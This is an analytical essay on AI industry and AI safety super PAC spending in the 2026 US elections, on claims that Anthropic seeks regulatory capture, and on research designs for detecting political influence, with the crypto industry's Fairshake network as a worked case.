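Navigator's figures suggest that the concerns are at least partly separate. Its poll asked people to pick their top two worries about AI from a list that included higher energy costs. Safety and security, which covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, came first with 44%. Economic harm and harm to society followed with 35% each. Energy costs did not make the top three, even though utility bills were central to the local campaigns.

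The towns that voted are also an unusual sample, because people rarely organise a ballot measure against data centres where nobody objects to them. The results are good evidence that the industry loses when opponents get the question onto a ballot, but they can't be relied on to show what people think in places with no proposed site.

A politician can respond to the anger without supporting any AI safety rule. James Talarico, who won the Texas Senate race, wants to end the tax exemption. Representative Blake Moore of Utah defended data centres on national security grounds but called for local communities to have a say over water and other resources, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In principle, Congress could give communities more control over data centres while preempting state safety laws, and still claim to have listened to voters.

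The link to safety rules is more likely to be indirect. Data centre disputes make the AI industry less popular and AI more visible, which makes it politically riskier to be seen as the industry's ally. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, as saying that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". A voter who first notices AI because of a proposed data centre may later pay attention to who is funding a candidate.

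### How spending can work against the spender

If political money works best when few people are watching, conspicuous spending may be less effective. Axios suggested in June that the industry's fundraising had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Some candidates campaigned against the money. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had tried to stop, won a state Senate seat after criticising AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent in the state's Senate race "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's affiliates had spent $4.8 million on that opponent.

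A backlash could outweigh the benefit of a super PAC's ads if enough voters learn who paid for them. As a hypothetical example, suppose the ads raise a candidate's support by 3 points, but a tenth of the voters who learn who paid turn against the candidate. If a fifth of all voters learn who paid, the candidate loses 2 points and still gains 1 overall. If two-fifths learn, the candidate loses 4 points and ends up 1 point worse off than without the ads. How many voters learn depends on how much the press and the other candidate talk about the donors, and a larger ad campaign gives them more to talk about.

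Alex Bores's race for a New York House seat is the usual evidence for a backlash. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the reaction brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode AI supports safety rules, so it has an interest in this account. The account also leaves out that Public First spent nearly twice as much to help Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him. Any rise in the polls could have come from Public First's ads, free publicity or voters getting to know a candidate who started out obscure.

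National polling fits the theory only partly. AI super PACs had spent about $50 million on congressional races by late June 2026, yet the share of Americans who ranked AI among their top five issues rose by only 4 points between December and August. It then rose by 10 points in two months, while the super PACs were spending much less. Many of their ads did not mention AI, so the ads were unlikely to draw much attention to it. Quinnipiac conducted its September poll after warnings about rogue AI agents, and such events are a more plausible cause of the later rise. News coverage of the money may have contributed but was probably not the main reason.

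Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated the remark as a confession. The remark is notable because OpenAI's president helped found the super PAC Leading the Future, but Altman also had a reason to distance the company from the group, which had upset OpenAI's staff. Saying that the money was not working is also different from saying that it backfired, which would mean it provoked a backlash that left donors worse off than if they had stayed out.

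In *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, Dayen (2026) makes the stronger claim that even the industry's richest donors held back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. This would explain why Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter and why, as Sledge found, its general election money went mostly to safe seats. These patterns are stronger evidence that donors feared a backlash than that one happened. Donors with money left over may also have seen few races worth entering, or may be saving it for the next Congress.

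If voters mostly want AI safety rules, a dollar spent on publicity could do more for the network that supports those rules than for Leading the Future. The pro-safety network would gain from anything that makes people think about AI, including attacks on its own candidates. Leading the Future has to help its candidates without drawing attention to the issue, which may be why so many of its ads were about other subjects.

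The industry can respond by choosing less visible methods, such as lobbying and ads from nonprofits with anonymous donors. Sledge compares the AI networks with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, which moved its election spending out of public view during the 2026 campaign. If AI donors did the same, the spending totals would fall and voters would hear less about the money. Culpepper's theory predicts that business has the most influence under those conditions, so lower election spending would be weak evidence that public opinion had limited the industry's influence.

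## Cross-party safety advocacy and the money behind it

Most Americans want AI safety rules. A loose coalition of former congressmen, advocacy groups, unions, state officials and senators from both parties does much of the work of drafting bills, finding sponsors and negotiating provisions such as audit requirements. Its members joined for different reasons, but they most clearly share opposition to a federal law that would override state AI laws and put little in their place. Some of them also have a wealthy but awkward ally in Anthropic, which is paying to promote rules it would have to obey.

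### Who joined, and why

Former House members Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First. They planned to raise $50 million for candidates who support AI safeguards, to counter the industry's groups, according to Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. In their launch statements, quoted in Eth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Stewart stressed "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created", and Carson listed risks to children, jobs, national security and humanity.

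Stewart also chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that former Trump officials founded. *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) lists the team's aims as harnessing American innovation, protecting families, upholding human dignity and strengthening national security. A Republican can support these aims without defending regulation in general.

Carson's other organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), campaigns in Washington, while Encode AI, which began as a youth group, does much of its work on state bills. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, goes further. It has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. After the midterms, Kleinman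 (2026) wrote in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". The label "pro-human" can cover both people worried about children's chatbots and people worried about human extinction.

Child-safety and family groups believe AI is already causing harm, and some of their most effective campaigners are parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death. Unions worry about jobs and how employers use AI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists two teachers' organisations, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, among the funders of Guardrails Alliance.

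State attorneys general have a professional interest, since a federal ceiling could take away laws they enforce. They also have other tools, and in October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin note that the attorneys general borrowed a consumer-protection approach from New Mexico's case against Meta.

Republican governors want to keep their states' power too, and some object to the technology more broadly. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* names Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri as conservatives who worry about what AI does to families, children and local communities. Their proposals tend to restrict minors' access to chatbots or the building of data centres. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against the 2025 ban on state AI laws because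 she feared it would undo protections for children and musicians. She had worked for years on children's online safety with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

### Letters, bills, hearings and ads

The coalition's cheapest method is the joint letter. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the proposed ban on state AI laws, and in June 17 Republican governors did the same. The governors' letter probably helped wavering Republican senators more, because it let them oppose the ban without appearing to side with Democrats. The Future of Life Institute also sought signatures from both parties for its superintelligence statement, whose signers include Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

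Advocates also help write legislation. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, meaning it helps draft the bill and organises support. Encode and the Secure AI Project were among the sponsors of SB 53, California's AI safety law. In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers to put their most advanced models through federal testing before release. That September, parents testified before Hawley's subcommittee about chatbots and their children's deaths. The next month, the two senators introduced a bill to bar AI companions for minors.

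None of this work requires campaign money. Most of it helps legislators who already agree with the coalition, which is how Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying in general. The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, before Public First existed, so the coalition was on the winning side of a federal fight without a super PAC. But its members now want to pass bills, which is harder than stopping them.

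Election spending is the newest method. Early in 2026, Public First Action began asking candidates to state their positions on AI because it wanted to make the subject a standard part of campaigns, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). In June, its Republican super PAC spent nearly $880,000 in one week on ads for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, Deseret News (2026) reported. Stewart told the paper he wanted "reasonable guidelines for AI development". In November, Maloy and two other House members announced an outline for an AI safety bill. She may have acted partly out of gratitude for the help, or Public First may have picked her because she already held these views.

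### What divides the members

The coalition's breadth makes some bargains very difficult. If Congress offered strict outside testing of frontier models in exchange for overriding every state AI law, a group that mainly fears biological weapons might accept. But a group that wants state limits on children's chatbots would give up its main goal and gain almost nothing.

The preemption clause in the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on developing models but not laws on using them. At least some chatbot rules would therefore have survived, although critics told Roll Call that the clause would override more state laws in practice. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed it, partly because states had done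 more for child safety and consumers.

ARI also ran ads against the draft in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. In *The Flood*, Leicht writes that the ads didn't mention the draft's safety provisions and emphasized preemption's alleged links to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht thinks the coalition deliberately bet that any deal would improve with time, and deliberately allied itself with unions, populists and child-safety groups that would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on frontier models. As a result, in Leicht's account, a politician who wants to strike such a deal expects attacks from safety advocates as well as from industry. Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias, but the problem seems real, because legislators can't easily learn which compromises are possible if proposing one brings hostile ads.

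Public First wants both parties to champion AI safety, while Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which Gage classes as "AI Populists", want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. These two groups also see the main problem as who controls AI, whereas Public First's supporters fear that the technology itself could be catastrophic. Guardrails Alliance aims to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, candidates may also find it embarrassing to accept help from Anthropic's allies.

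Working with Republicans has required some flexibility about federal preemption of state AI laws. The Texas Tribune lists preserving state authority over AI among Public First Action's priorities, but the group's Republican super PAC backed Alex Mealer, a Texas candidate who wanted uniform national rules and hoped to write President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urges Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". The network also supported Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat who wanted a federal framework that left state rules alone. If both had been in Congress, they might have voted against each other on preemption, the coalition's most important issue.

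Even people who agree that AI could be catastrophic disagree about what developers should do. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, describe a dispute between advocates who want developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities and others who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. The second view is much more favorable to Anthropic, which understandably makes outsiders suspicious.

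### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or one company in it, gets regulation to serve its own interests. A large firm can gain from strict rules if smaller competitors can't afford to comply. It can also gain if the law requires what the firm already does, since its rivals then have to catch up.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he also has interests at stake.

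The capture charge grew more serious once Anthropic began giving money to Public First Action. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic", which overstates Anthropic's share in the public figures, $40 million of at least $100 million. Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic with OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as part of a small set of "Big AI" donors seeking their preferred policies. Anthropic's gifts can't pay for election work. That makes its case legally different but doesn't answer the capture charge, because a company could also win favourable rules through public education.

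Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the accusation, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He added that the company preferred a uniform federal standard but had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

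When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) argued that opponents of AI safeguards had received "vast resources" while few organised efforts supported safeguards. It denied that the policies were for its own benefit, saying they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". By July, Anthropic said that transparency alone was not enough and that it wanted to make the policy debate more prominent.

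### Who would carry the burden

Statements of motive can't settle the matter, but the rules themselves provide some evidence. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Amodei says that Anthropic supported this threshold to protect start-ups and proposed an early version of it. Anthropic's own revenue was running at $7 billion a year by October 2025, up from $1 billion nine months earlier, so it had not exempted itself. (The protection for smaller companies is not complete. One that trains a model above the law's computing threshold must still publish a report on it and report critical incidents.)

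Thresholds matter because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that paperwork and outside reviewers cost every developer $5 million a year. That would be 5% of revenue for a company earning $100 million, 1% for one earning $500 million and about 0.07% for Anthropic at $7 billion. If the rule covered everyone, Anthropic would have a clear advantage over the smallest company. With a threshold at $500 million, the smallest company would pay nothing, and the company that had just crossed the threshold would be worst off, paying 14 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic. So if the rules protect Anthropic from anyone, they protect it from the few mid-sized challengers that train frontier models, not from start-ups in general.

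In June 2026 Anthropic proposed tougher rules in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would impose duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would therefore cover a start-up with modest revenue but heavy spending, which SB 53's safety-framework duty would not. Such a start-up could become a serious rival to Anthropic, but it could also train a dangerous model, so the spending test makes sense for safety whether or not it also helps Anthropic.

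Penalties under the framework would rise with global revenue, and an independent evaluator would publish its own view of each developer's risks. The government would also have some way to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei wrote that month that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's proposal of a power to block releases is hard to explain as simple self-interest, because the company trains some of the most capable models and would be one of the first to face it. But it already employs people who test models for these dangers and report the results, so it might get through a review faster than its competitors. Proposing a strict law also carries little risk for a company if Congress is unlikely to pass it.

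Other parts of the agenda look more like ordinary business interests, and on these it is hardest to tell the company's stated principles from its pursuit of profit. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would slow its Chinese competitors and might leave more chips for American buyers. It also wants to curb distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Neither policy would impose a new safety requirement on Anthropic, and both would make its models harder to match. There are also security arguments for each, and Amodei says that Anthropic gives up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

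Sacks's claim about start-ups therefore looks weak. A milder charge is more plausible, namely that Anthropic favours rules that resemble its own practice and cost it less than they cost many rivals. That could be true even if everyone at the company wants the rules for safety reasons. A better test would be what Anthropic asks for when a strict bill is close to passing and a weaker clause would save it money.

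### Whether opposing sums cancel

By 6 November, safety and populist super PACs had spent $44.4 million on federal elections and the Leading the Future side had spent $27.9 million, according to the campaign finance tracker that Gage cites. Opposing spending can cancel out only if both sides spend on the same race with similar effect per dollar, so the $16.5 million difference should not be read as the safety side's advantage.

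Public First and Leading the Future rarely opposed each other in the same race. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that the only such contest up to June had been the New York primary in which Alex Bores ran. Safety groups, including allies outside the Public First network, spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed, won and promised to be guided by neither. He also pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores. The spending was therefore never likely to make much difference to how the winner would vote on AI, though Bores's defeat may have deprived Congress of a member who knows how to draft a safety bill.

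Kovacevich thinks both networks were also sending a message to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to support those who did. If legislators find the two messages equally believable, the promise may offset the threat. Leicht thinks candidates instead avoid the subject because they notice that AI money turns a race into a fight about AI. He writes that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a stand. If he is right, equal spending by the two networks would still leave fewer sponsors for any AI bill than if neither had spent, which would help whichever side prefers the current law.

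Eth expects nearly the opposite, because a fight between two large super PACs draws more attention to AI, so even money spent against regulation could lead to stricter rules. Both effects may be real at different times, since politicians may avoid the subject while few voters care and compete over it once many do. By late June, when AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million, the research firm Blue Rose Research had found that AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue, though it still ranked only 29th of 39, according to Rogelberg. That is consistent with Eth's argument, but it doesn't show that the spending caused the rise.

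The two sums also depend on each other. Kovacevich argues that Leading the Future's donors were reacting to Anthropic's work on state laws. Public First was formed in response to Leading the Future, and its organisers told Axios that their fundraising surged in June because of a backlash against attacks on candidates who favour regulation. A researcher estimating what would have happened without the industry's super PACs therefore has to subtract some of the safety money too.

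### Rules that both companies can accept

Rival donors could also change the debate by agreeing on rules. The companies' published proposals offer a rough test of whether they might, although OpenAI says that Leading the Future doesn't speak for it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in the same month as Anthropic's framework, gives a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office.

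| Issue | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | An independent evaluator assesses the risks and publishes a review | Yearly audits of compliance, plus periodic technical assessments |
| Stopping a release | Options include bans on new releases and limits on models already in use | CAISI tests the most capable models and recommends changes but cannot block them |
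| Delays | No deadline for reviews before release | Developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline |
| State laws | Preemption only if federal rules match the framework's strongest measures, and only for the functions they cover | Preemption of state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework is in place |

Both companies accept published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and some kind of outside check. They disagree about whether the government may stop a release and how much Congress must enact before it overrides the states. Zvi, a commentator who takes catastrophic risk seriously, wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that trading safety rules for preemption, as OpenAI proposed, could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details were good. Most child-safety groups and unions would get little from that deal.

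Agreement of this kind could raise the minimum required of developers but also limit how far the rules go. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, writes that OpenAI wants states to pass laws that "mirror one another" and warns against "policy creep". A state that followed this advice would adopt the duties that California, New York and Illinois already impose and add no others.

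It is not clear that political money brought the companies together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that OpenAI published its blueprint a day after a White House order on advanced AI and in the same week as the Obernolte–Trahan draft. OpenAI also used the three states' bills and laws as its starting point. A company that expects regulation has good reason to propose a version it can accept, even if no super PAC is making threats.

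Illinois shows what such an agreement can produce. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, the state's AI safety bill, and it passed the House unanimously, with only five senators opposed, according to the Daily Herald. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress fought its audit requirement. The first two have long had Google, Meta and Amazon as members, so the dispute does not fit a simple account of leading developers capturing regulation at the expense of small firms. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a safety group and a state agency. It does not separate their requests, so it is unclear from that account whether Anthropic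 asked for a weaker audit or a more workable one. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the result "relatively modest" because auditors will check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework.

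## How the claims can be told apart, with the crypto industry as a worked case

A link between donations and votes fits exchange and amplification equally well, since funded members will vote the industry's way more often whether they traded their votes or already agreed with the donors. A bigger sample would make the estimate of that link more precise but wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

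### Why the link is ambiguous

A researcher can try to separate the two with a simple regression, an equation that divides a result among its possible causes:

V = α + βM + γP + ε

V is the share of a legislator's votes that favor the industry. M is 1 if the legislator received the industry's money and 0 if not. P is the legislator's view before any money arrived, 1 for friendly and 0 for opposed. α is a constant, and ε covers everything else. β is the effect of money on V among legislators who started with the same view. It must be above zero under exchange and zero under pure amplification.

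P is hard to observe. A researcher who leaves it out will estimate β + γδ instead of β, where δ is the share of funded members who are friendly minus the share of unfunded members who are friendly.

In a hypothetical group of 100 legislators, half are friendly to the industry and half are opposed. Friendly members vote with the industry 90% of the time and opposed members 10% of the time, and money has no effect on anyone's vote. Donors fund 40 of the friendly members and 10 of the opposed ones, perhaps out of courtesy to a committee chair.

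| Prior view | Funded members | Votes for the industry | Unfunded members | Votes for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 40 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| Opposed | 10 | 10% | 40 | 10% |
| All | 50 | 74% | 50 | 26% |

Funded members vote the industry's way nearly three times as often as unfunded members, even though β is zero. The whole 48-point gap comes from γδ, which is 0.8 × 0.6. It disappears when the researcher compares funded friendly members with unfunded friendly members.

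That comparison needs an accurate record of prior views. Suppose the record is wrong for one in five legislators, funded and unfunded alike. Among the members it lists as friendly, the funded ones will vote the industry's way 85% of the time and the unfunded ones 50%. A researcher who controls for recorded views will then find a 35-point effect of funding that doesn't exist. This is a serious problem for AI, because many members had no public position on safety rules before 2025 and party is a poor substitute for one.

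The bias can also hide a real effect. For example, donors might ignore their reliable supporters and fund only 20 wavering members, whose support for the industry rises from 30% to 50% as a result. If the other 80 members also average 50%, a study will find no difference between the two groups. Many studies of votes and contributions find no link, and Chamon and Kaplan describe the literature's success as mixed, with significant links for some industries. A researcher can't learn much about β from either result without also knowing how donors chose whom to fund.

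Money is hard to measure too. Bombardini and Trebbi note that a company worried about boycotts or angry staff may prefer channels that leave fewer records. For large American companies in the S&P 500 in 2015–16, they added up campaign gifts, lobbying, politically motivated charity, employees' votes and political connections. The average was about $7 million per company, and the median was $2.6 million. A corporate PAC can give a candidate only $5,000 per election, so a study that sets M from PAC records alone will miss most of some companies' political activity.

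### What each claim predicts

The claims do differ on other things that researchers can observe.

| Claim | A member's position over time | Timing | Bill text | Races that donors choose | When voters pay more attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Moves towards the donor among members who get support | Close to the support, or to the promise of it | Changes in clauses that funded members control | Likely winners and committee members, whatever their earlier views | Favours cost more votes, so donors get fewer |
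| Deterrence | Moves towards the donor, or goes quiet, even among members who got nothing | After a visible attack or threat | Weak from the first draft, or no bill at all | A few loud attacks on critics, with large reserves | Threats weaken if critics gain voters by resisting |
| Selection | Stays the same | When new members take their seats | Changes as the membership changes | Close races between candidates who disagree | Ads on other subjects do less to decide races |
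| Amplification | Stays the same, but allies work harder | The position comes before the money | Allies' bills arrive sooner and in better shape | Allies, including safe ones with influence | Positions hold, and effort shifts to the popular side |
| Public opinion | Moves towards voters, whoever pays | After events or changes in the polls | Prominent duties follow opinion, though obscure clauses may not | Donors avoid conspicuous fights over the issue | Positions move further towards voters |

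Gifts to safe incumbents fit both exchange and amplification, so separating the two takes more than a list of races. A dated record of what each member said and did can distinguish them, although a senator who changes position a month before a super PAC's ads run might be responding to new evidence.

The regression can fail completely to detect deterrence. If a threat frightens funded and unfunded members equally, both groups vote the industry's way, and the estimate of β is zero even though the industry's influence is at its greatest.

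Several of the claims can also be true at once. In a single year, a network might help elect one friendly candidate, frighten ten undecided legislators and supply draft amendments to thirty allies.

### Research designs and what they miss

Tracking the same legislators over time controls for fixed differences between them, such as ideology. This method misses influence that began before the records did, and it can mislead when a member changes position hoping for money that arrives later.

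Experiments deal with that problem by making the choice at random. Kalla and Broockman randomised how a group described its members in requests for meetings. A safety group with only enough staff to brief half of the interested offices could choose them by lottery, then compare how many amendments each half produced. That would test Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as a subsidy quite directly. Anyone spending $10 million on an attack is unlikely to choose the target at random, so experiments will probably never cover the spending that worries legislators most.

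An alternative is to study changes in committee seats, as Powell and Grimmer did. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a 2025 study by Edoardo Teso, who found that executives' and directors' donations to a member of Congress rose by 11% when the member joined a committee relevant to their company. This suggests that at least some personal gifts serve business aims, which matters for AI because individuals supply much of Leading the Future's money. The finding leaves open whether the donors got what they wanted.

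The order in which legislators sign on to a bill may also be informative. *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers* (2018) links legislators who share campaign donors, then tests whether one member's decision to cosponsor a bill helps predict who will cosponsor next. A positive result would be consistent with donors influencing cosponsorship, but also with like-minded members talking to each other, if shared donors are partly a sign of shared views.

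Comparing drafts of bills is probably the most useful method for AI safety rules. A researcher could collect every version, date each change to a threshold or an audit clause, and match the changes against companies' written proposals. The best evidence would be a change that only one donor wanted and no legislator had suggested. This method would miss requests made by phone and bills that nobody dared to introduce.

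Threats are the hardest to test for because, as Bombardini and Trebbi warn, they may discipline politicians but "cannot be observed" in spending data. A partial solution is to compare how members' positions change after a prominent critic of the industry loses an election. Suppose support for an industry's bill then rises from 30% to 50% among members in close seats and from 30% to 40% among those in safe seats. The 10-point difference between these increases would be a rough estimate of the effect of fear. But members in close seats also pay more attention to voters, and members in safe seats can fear a primary challenge, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

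Documents sometimes surface later. Bombardini and Trebbi reproduce an "Influence Wheel" on which the tobacco company Philip Morris mapped its political methods, from lobbying to grassroots campaigns. Researchers know of it only because of lawsuits in the late 1990s.

### Fairshake and the 2024 election

The crypto industry is the best recent case to apply the table to. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is a major funder of both Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC network, and Leading the Future (Duong 2026). The two networks have also shared a spokesman, Josh Vlasto. Congress has held recorded votes on crypto bills, but hardly any on frontier AI.

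The Intercept (2024) reported that crypto companies and their backers collected over $197 million for the 2024 elections and put at least $133 million of it into federal races. Over $40 million went to Ohio alone, and about $10 million went to opposing Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*. About $10 million more went to each of the Senate races in Arizona and Michigan, where Fairshake backed the Democrats.

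The Ohio money helped Republican Bernie Moreno against Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the industry's toughest critics. Brown lost by just over 3.5 points. The Associated Press's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies* (2025) quotes his successor as chairman, Tim Scott, thanking a crypto conference "for getting rid of Sherrod Brown". Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

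This looks like both selection and deterrence, but the case for selection is weaker than Scott's thanks imply. A switch by fewer than 2 in 100 voters would have been enough for Brown to win, so $40 million of ads could have been decisive. But Donald Trump's presence on the same ballot could also have been decisive. He carried Ohio by 11.2 points, and Brown lost despite running well ahead of his party's presidential candidate.

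Brown would have lost the committee chair even if he had won reelection. Republicans came out of the 2024 elections with 53 Senate seats, and a Brown win would have left them with 52, still enough to control every committee. The crypto industry's money in Ohio may therefore have changed one of the Senate's 100 votes and warned other politicians against opposing the industry.

Armstrong makes the public-opinion claim instead, telling the Associated Press that the race showed how unpopular it is to oppose crypto. But the industry's ads rarely mentioned crypto, and voters who saw an ad about something else were not giving an opinion on crypto. In addition, 55% of adults told Pew that crypto is a very risky investment.

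### Crypto votes before and after Brown's defeat

Congress had begun to favour the industry before Brown lost. In May 2024 the House passed FIT21, a bill to divide regulation of digital assets between agencies, by 279 votes to 136, with 71 Democrats in favour. That month both chambers also voted to overturn accounting guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that discouraged banks from holding customers' crypto. The Senate, which had a Democratic majority, voted 60 to 38 for the measure, but President Biden vetoed it.

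These votes came six months before Brown's defeat, so they can't be a reaction to it. Crypto money could still have influenced them, since Porter had already lost her primary in March and Fairshake had already announced that it would target Brown. But bipartisan interest in crypto legislation began before Fairshake existed. Senators Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a broad crypto bill in 2022, although other crypto donors were giving heavily by then.

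In July 2025 Congress enacted the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, a form of cryptocurrency usually tied to the dollar. The Senate passed it by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour, and the House by 308 to 122. Selection can't explain much of that result. If Brown had held Moreno's seat and voted no, the Senate count would have been 67 to 31. The bill needed 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so opponents would have had to hold nine more seats than they did to block it.

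Deterrence could explain some of the 18 Democrats, since it works on members whom nobody has attacked. The best check is to compare the House votes on two similar bills, FIT21 and a successor, the CLARITY Act. The House passed the CLARITY Act on the same day as the GENIUS Act, with 78 Democrats voting for it and 134 against.

| House vote on how to regulate crypto markets | Democrats for | Democrats against | Share for |
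|---|---|---|---|
| FIT21, May 2024 | 71 | 133 | 35% |
| CLARITY Act, July 2025 | 78 | 134 | 37% |

If Brown's defeat had frightened many House Democrats, the change should have been bigger than that. The comparison is imperfect because the bills differed, some members were new, and by 2025 the Trump family had its own crypto business, which gave Democrats a new reason to vote no and may have offset the effect of fear. Still, the vote doesn't support the idea that Brown's defeat converted large numbers of House Democrats.

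The change of president explains more. Under Biden the SEC policed the industry aggressively. Under Trump, with a former adviser to the industry in charge of the agency, this "changed radically", according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). That change required no new law. Trump also wanted to sign crypto bills, so bipartisan support, which had ended in a veto in 2024, could now produce a law. Fairshake had stayed out of the presidential race, although some crypto executives backed Trump themselves.

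### Softer words and a lost vote

Some politicians did change their tone. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reports that Stand With Crypto, a Coinbase-backed advocacy group, raised its grade for Representative Chris Pappas of New Hampshire from F to A within eight months in 2025. Pappas had voted against two pro-crypto bills the year before. He was now running for the Senate, in a race where Fairshake could have spent heavily against him. Brown, seeking a comeback, promised to keep "an open mind", and Republicans noticed that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had softened too.

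This is the best evidence for deterrence in the crypto case. After a conspicuous defeat, politicians who had received no help from Fairshake moved in the direction that donors wanted. But the evidence covers only what they said and how they were graded, and the grades come from a group with a stake in showing that politicians are becoming more supportive.

The Senate vote on the CLARITY Act was a harder test. The bill would have divided oversight between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, giving the CFTC most of the control. Critics saw this as a way to avoid scrutiny, which the industry denied. The Banking Committee approved the bill in May 2026 with votes from all 13 Republicans and two Democrats. On 15 September it failed on the Senate floor by 49 votes to 50, when it needed 60. All the Democrats who voted and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS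 News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Ruben Gallego of Arizona voted against the crypto industry on its top priority, although it had supported their campaigns with about $10 million each. Both had voted for the GENIUS Act. Slotkin told the Washington Examiner that she doesn't "owe anyone a vote on anything" and attributed the support to her earlier record in the House (*Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism*, 2026). This is what amplification predicts, and it contradicts a simple form of exchange, in which $10 million secures a senator's vote on the donor's top priority. A subtler form is still possible if the two senators won the industry concessions in the text before voting no, but checking that would require comparing the drafts.

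The date is also hard to explain by deterrence, because Democrats should have been most afraid seven weeks before an election, with Fairshake at full strength. They may have expected to control the Senate soon and be able to write a better bill.

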